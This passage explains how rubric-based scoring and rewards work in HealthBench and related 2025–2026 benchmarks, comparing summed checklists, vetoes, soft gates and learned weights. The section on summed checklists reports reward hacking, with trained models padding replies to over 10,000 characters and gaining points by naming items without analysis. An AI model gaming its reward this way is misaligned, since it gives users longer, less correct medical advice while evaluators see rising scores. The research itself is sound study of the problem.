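### How HealthBench assigns its points

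HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it. Physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and assigned each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The score follows the formula above, with penalties subtracted from the numerator but left out of the denominator.

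In the warfarin example, even the maximum penalty of 10 would only produce a tie. Physicians can get around this limit by covering the same behaviour twice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a rubric for a patient with haemophilia whose bleeding won't stop. An answer gains 10 points for telling the user in the first sentence or two to call for help, and loses 10 for not directing them to emergency help at all. Mentioning fluids earns 7 points and giving a specific dose of clotting factor earns 8. Telling the user to call at once therefore scores 20 points more than never telling them, which exceeds the 15 points available for everything else. An answer that says only to call for help scores 10/25, or 0.4, while one that gives both treatments but never mentions help scores 0.2.

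The assistant that Ravichandran and colleagues tested recommended fluids but gave no dose and didn't mention calling for help, so its total score was −3. Ravichandran and colleagues raise negative scores to zero, whereas *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes an official procedure that allows a conversation's score to be negative. Raising negative scores to zero makes a bad answer look no worse than an empty one, so *MA-Bench* (2026), a planning benchmark, keeps them.

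Some criteria already contain logical conditions. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, studied HealthBench Professional, a related benchmark with 525 conversations. Its physicians often wrote criteria that required "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", and the second kind is a conjunction feature. Dixit and Hosseini split these criteria into separate items with equal shares of the points and regraded the same answers. In the affected conversations, splitting the "all of" criteria raised scores by 18.9 points, and splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered them by 8.2 to 15.9 points. The ranking of six models stayed the same.

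As with Dawes's crude sums, training is a harder test than ranking ordinary cases, because the model searches for the highest score.

### Rubrics as rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 20,000 medical questions and 20,000 science questions. For each question, a stronger model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the researchers converted these labels to weights of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. They worded pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earned the points. The small model wrote 16 answers to each question, GPT-4o-mini graded them, and training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

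Gunjal and colleagues compared two ways of using the list. In one, the grader checked each criterion separately and a program computed the weighted sum. In the other, the grader read all the criteria with their labels and gave the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked best overall. On HealthBench, models trained with it scored up to 31 per cent higher, in relative terms, than models trained on ratings made without a rubric. Gunjal and colleagues consider fixed sums easier to interpret but sometimes brittle. Their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the combining rule, because a grader that rates the whole answer can also react to an error that isn't on the list.

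The importance labels made little difference. On 1,000 HealthBench questions, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2 per cent, and one trained without the labels scored 38.8 per cent. Dropping the pitfalls left the score at 37.2 per cent, while keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9 per cent. The source of the criteria mattered more. Models scored 35.9 per cent when trained with rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers, 34.8 per cent with physicians' rubrics, and 32.0 per cent with rubrics written without a reference answer.

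### What models learn from a summed checklist

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, asked three leading models to compare answers from before and after rubric-based training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8 per cent of prompts when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4 per cent when they did not. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, but factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

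Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the lists were incomplete. About 90 per cent of the weight was for including something, and under 9 per cent was for being correct or leaving something out. A designer can easily list facts that an answer should mention, but not every way it might mislead or ramble. The trained model then behaves like the company's ranking system, which sacrificed whatever its objective omitted. This evidence is correlational, since the researchers didn't retrain the model on better-balanced lists.

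*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests the combining rule more directly by changing only how the criteria are combined, not their wording. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen3-4B, on two HealthBench measures. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria like those used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate physician criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

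| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with other weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 36.8 | 35.0 |

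When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the model trained on the sum replied with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria. The summed reward already encouraged such replies before training began. Adding the name of a relevant item to an answer, without any analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

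In a sum, each criterion always adds the same amount. In an all-or-nothing group with weight W, a small increase in the chance of meeting one criterion raises the expected score in proportion to

W × (product of the chances of meeting the others),

if the chances are independent. With two other criteria, each met 10 per cent of the time, this is 0.01W. If the model meets each of them 90 per cent of the time, it is 0.81W. Easy additions therefore earn almost nothing until the rest of the group is in place. But large groups also give the model less to learn from. When all the criteria formed one group, about two-thirds of the sets of answers to the same question received identical rewards.

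The combining rule was only part of the problem. Regrouping recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, but no rubric reward in the table came close to the original model's 54.1. Missing criteria probably explain some of the remaining loss, because nothing on the lists penalised needless tests or burying the main advice. One set of new weights was unsuccessful, but that doesn't show that every set would fail.

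The plain sum did better elsewhere. Appropriateness fell by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. On ResearchQA, a benchmark that rewards broad coverage, the plain sum scored 62.9 and the rewritten groups scored 61.1.

### Vetoes, gates and prerequisites

Several designs from 2026 let some criteria override the others. *KWBench* (2026), a benchmark of professional work, gives a task zero if the answer fails any mandatory criterion. Otherwise the score is

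0.40 + 0.35 × (share of good-to-have criteria met) + 0.25 × (share of ideal criteria met).

In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), the reward is zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) uses a similar veto, multiplying the weighted sum by zero if an answer violates any criterion designed to catch cheating. If the warfarin rubric treated recommending ibuprofen as a veto, the fluent answer would score zero under any of these rules. *DeliverBench* (2026) gives its fatal criteria no weight and checks them separately, which works for reporting a model's performance but is harder to use in training, which usually requires a single number.

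A gate can also do worse than a sum. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) consider criteria that should count only under certain conditions. For example, credit for using evidence should depend on getting the facts right, and a penalty for omitting a medical caveat should apply only if the answer gives clinical advice. They mapped these dependencies for each rubric and trained two small models with different rules for combining criteria. The table gives average scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

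| Combining rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Hard gate | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Weighted sum, conditions written into the criteria | 69.9 | 70.4 |
| Soft gate | 72.6 | 73.9 |

For a criterion with one prerequisite, the soft gate replaces the grader's score p with

p × (q + (1 − q)λ),

where q is the score for the prerequisite and λ is the share of credit that survives if the prerequisite fails. Lv and colleagues set λ to 0.6 for weak prerequisites, 0.2 for strong ones and 0 for conditions that decide whether a criterion applies at all. If p is 0.9, q is 0.3 and λ is 0.2, the criterion counts as about 0.40. A plain sum would count it as 0.9, and a hard gate would ignore it.

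The formula equals λp + (1 − λ)pq. With yes-or-no scores, pq is the conjunction of the criterion and its prerequisite, so the soft gate is still a weighted sum with conjunction features added. The hard gate keeps only the conjunction, and Lv and colleagues suggest that this loses valid credit when the grader makes mistakes, since one wrongly failed prerequisite cancels everything that depends on it. The prerequisite links also have to be correct. On HealthBench, the score was 62.9 with the correct links, 55.8 with randomly rearranged links, and 56.7 with the plain sum.

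*MBABench-2.0* (2026), which grades financial spreadsheets, handles conditions more simply. If one of its 36 conditional criteria doesn't apply to a task, the program drops it and shares its weight among the other criteria in the same category.

### Learned weights and distances

*Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) still sums the criteria but learns their weights. A language model picks the more important criterion in every pair, and a program converts these choices into weights. The learned weights were up to 5.79 per cent more accurate than equal weights at predicting which of two answers was preferred. The number of comparisons grows quickly with the number of criteria, reaching 190 for 20 criteria.

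*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) instead bases the weights on how confidently the grader can judge each criterion. These weights reflect reliability rather than importance, so a serious error that is hard to detect could count for little. Even equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a grader's scores may differ more between good and bad answers on one criterion than on another. The same scaling problem led Bıyık and colleagues to rescale their driving features.

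*MatrixReward* (2026) replaces the sum with a measure of how close an answer is to an ideal profile and how far it is from a poor one. This raised the average score on four benchmarks from 59.83 to 63.02. With fixed profiles the score was 60.81, so most of the gain came from building the profiles out of the best and worst scores in each group of answers. An answer's reward can therefore change when the other answers change, just as a robot's choice could change with the available routes when it measured slack from the safest one.

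### Criteria that only a language model can check

Writing features in words makes it easier for designers to specify a concept without a formula, but it makes the measurements less reliable. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-4o-mini agreed with their panel of stronger judges on 82.9 per cent of medical criteria, compared with 92.1 per cent for GPT-OSS-120B. As training went on, the share of a model's newly earned points that all three panel members rejected rose from 39 to 65 per cent with the weaker grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 per cent with the stronger one. In about a third of the wrongly credited cases, the answer met only part of a criterion with several requirements, so such criteria are hard to grade even though they are easy to write. Changing the weights doesn't correct these errors, because the feature values are wrong.

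A list of criteria written in words can also be incomplete or inconsistent. Dixit and Hosseini asked five models to look for gaps in HealthBench Professional, and a majority found a missing criterion in 89.1 per cent of conversations, although the models often disagreed about which rubrics were faulty. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, describes a conversation about postpartum depression in which merging several physicians' lists had produced two contradictory criteria, one worth +5 and the other −9. A reviewer resolved the conflict by penalizing only advice to consume more caffeine than is appropriate while breastfeeding.
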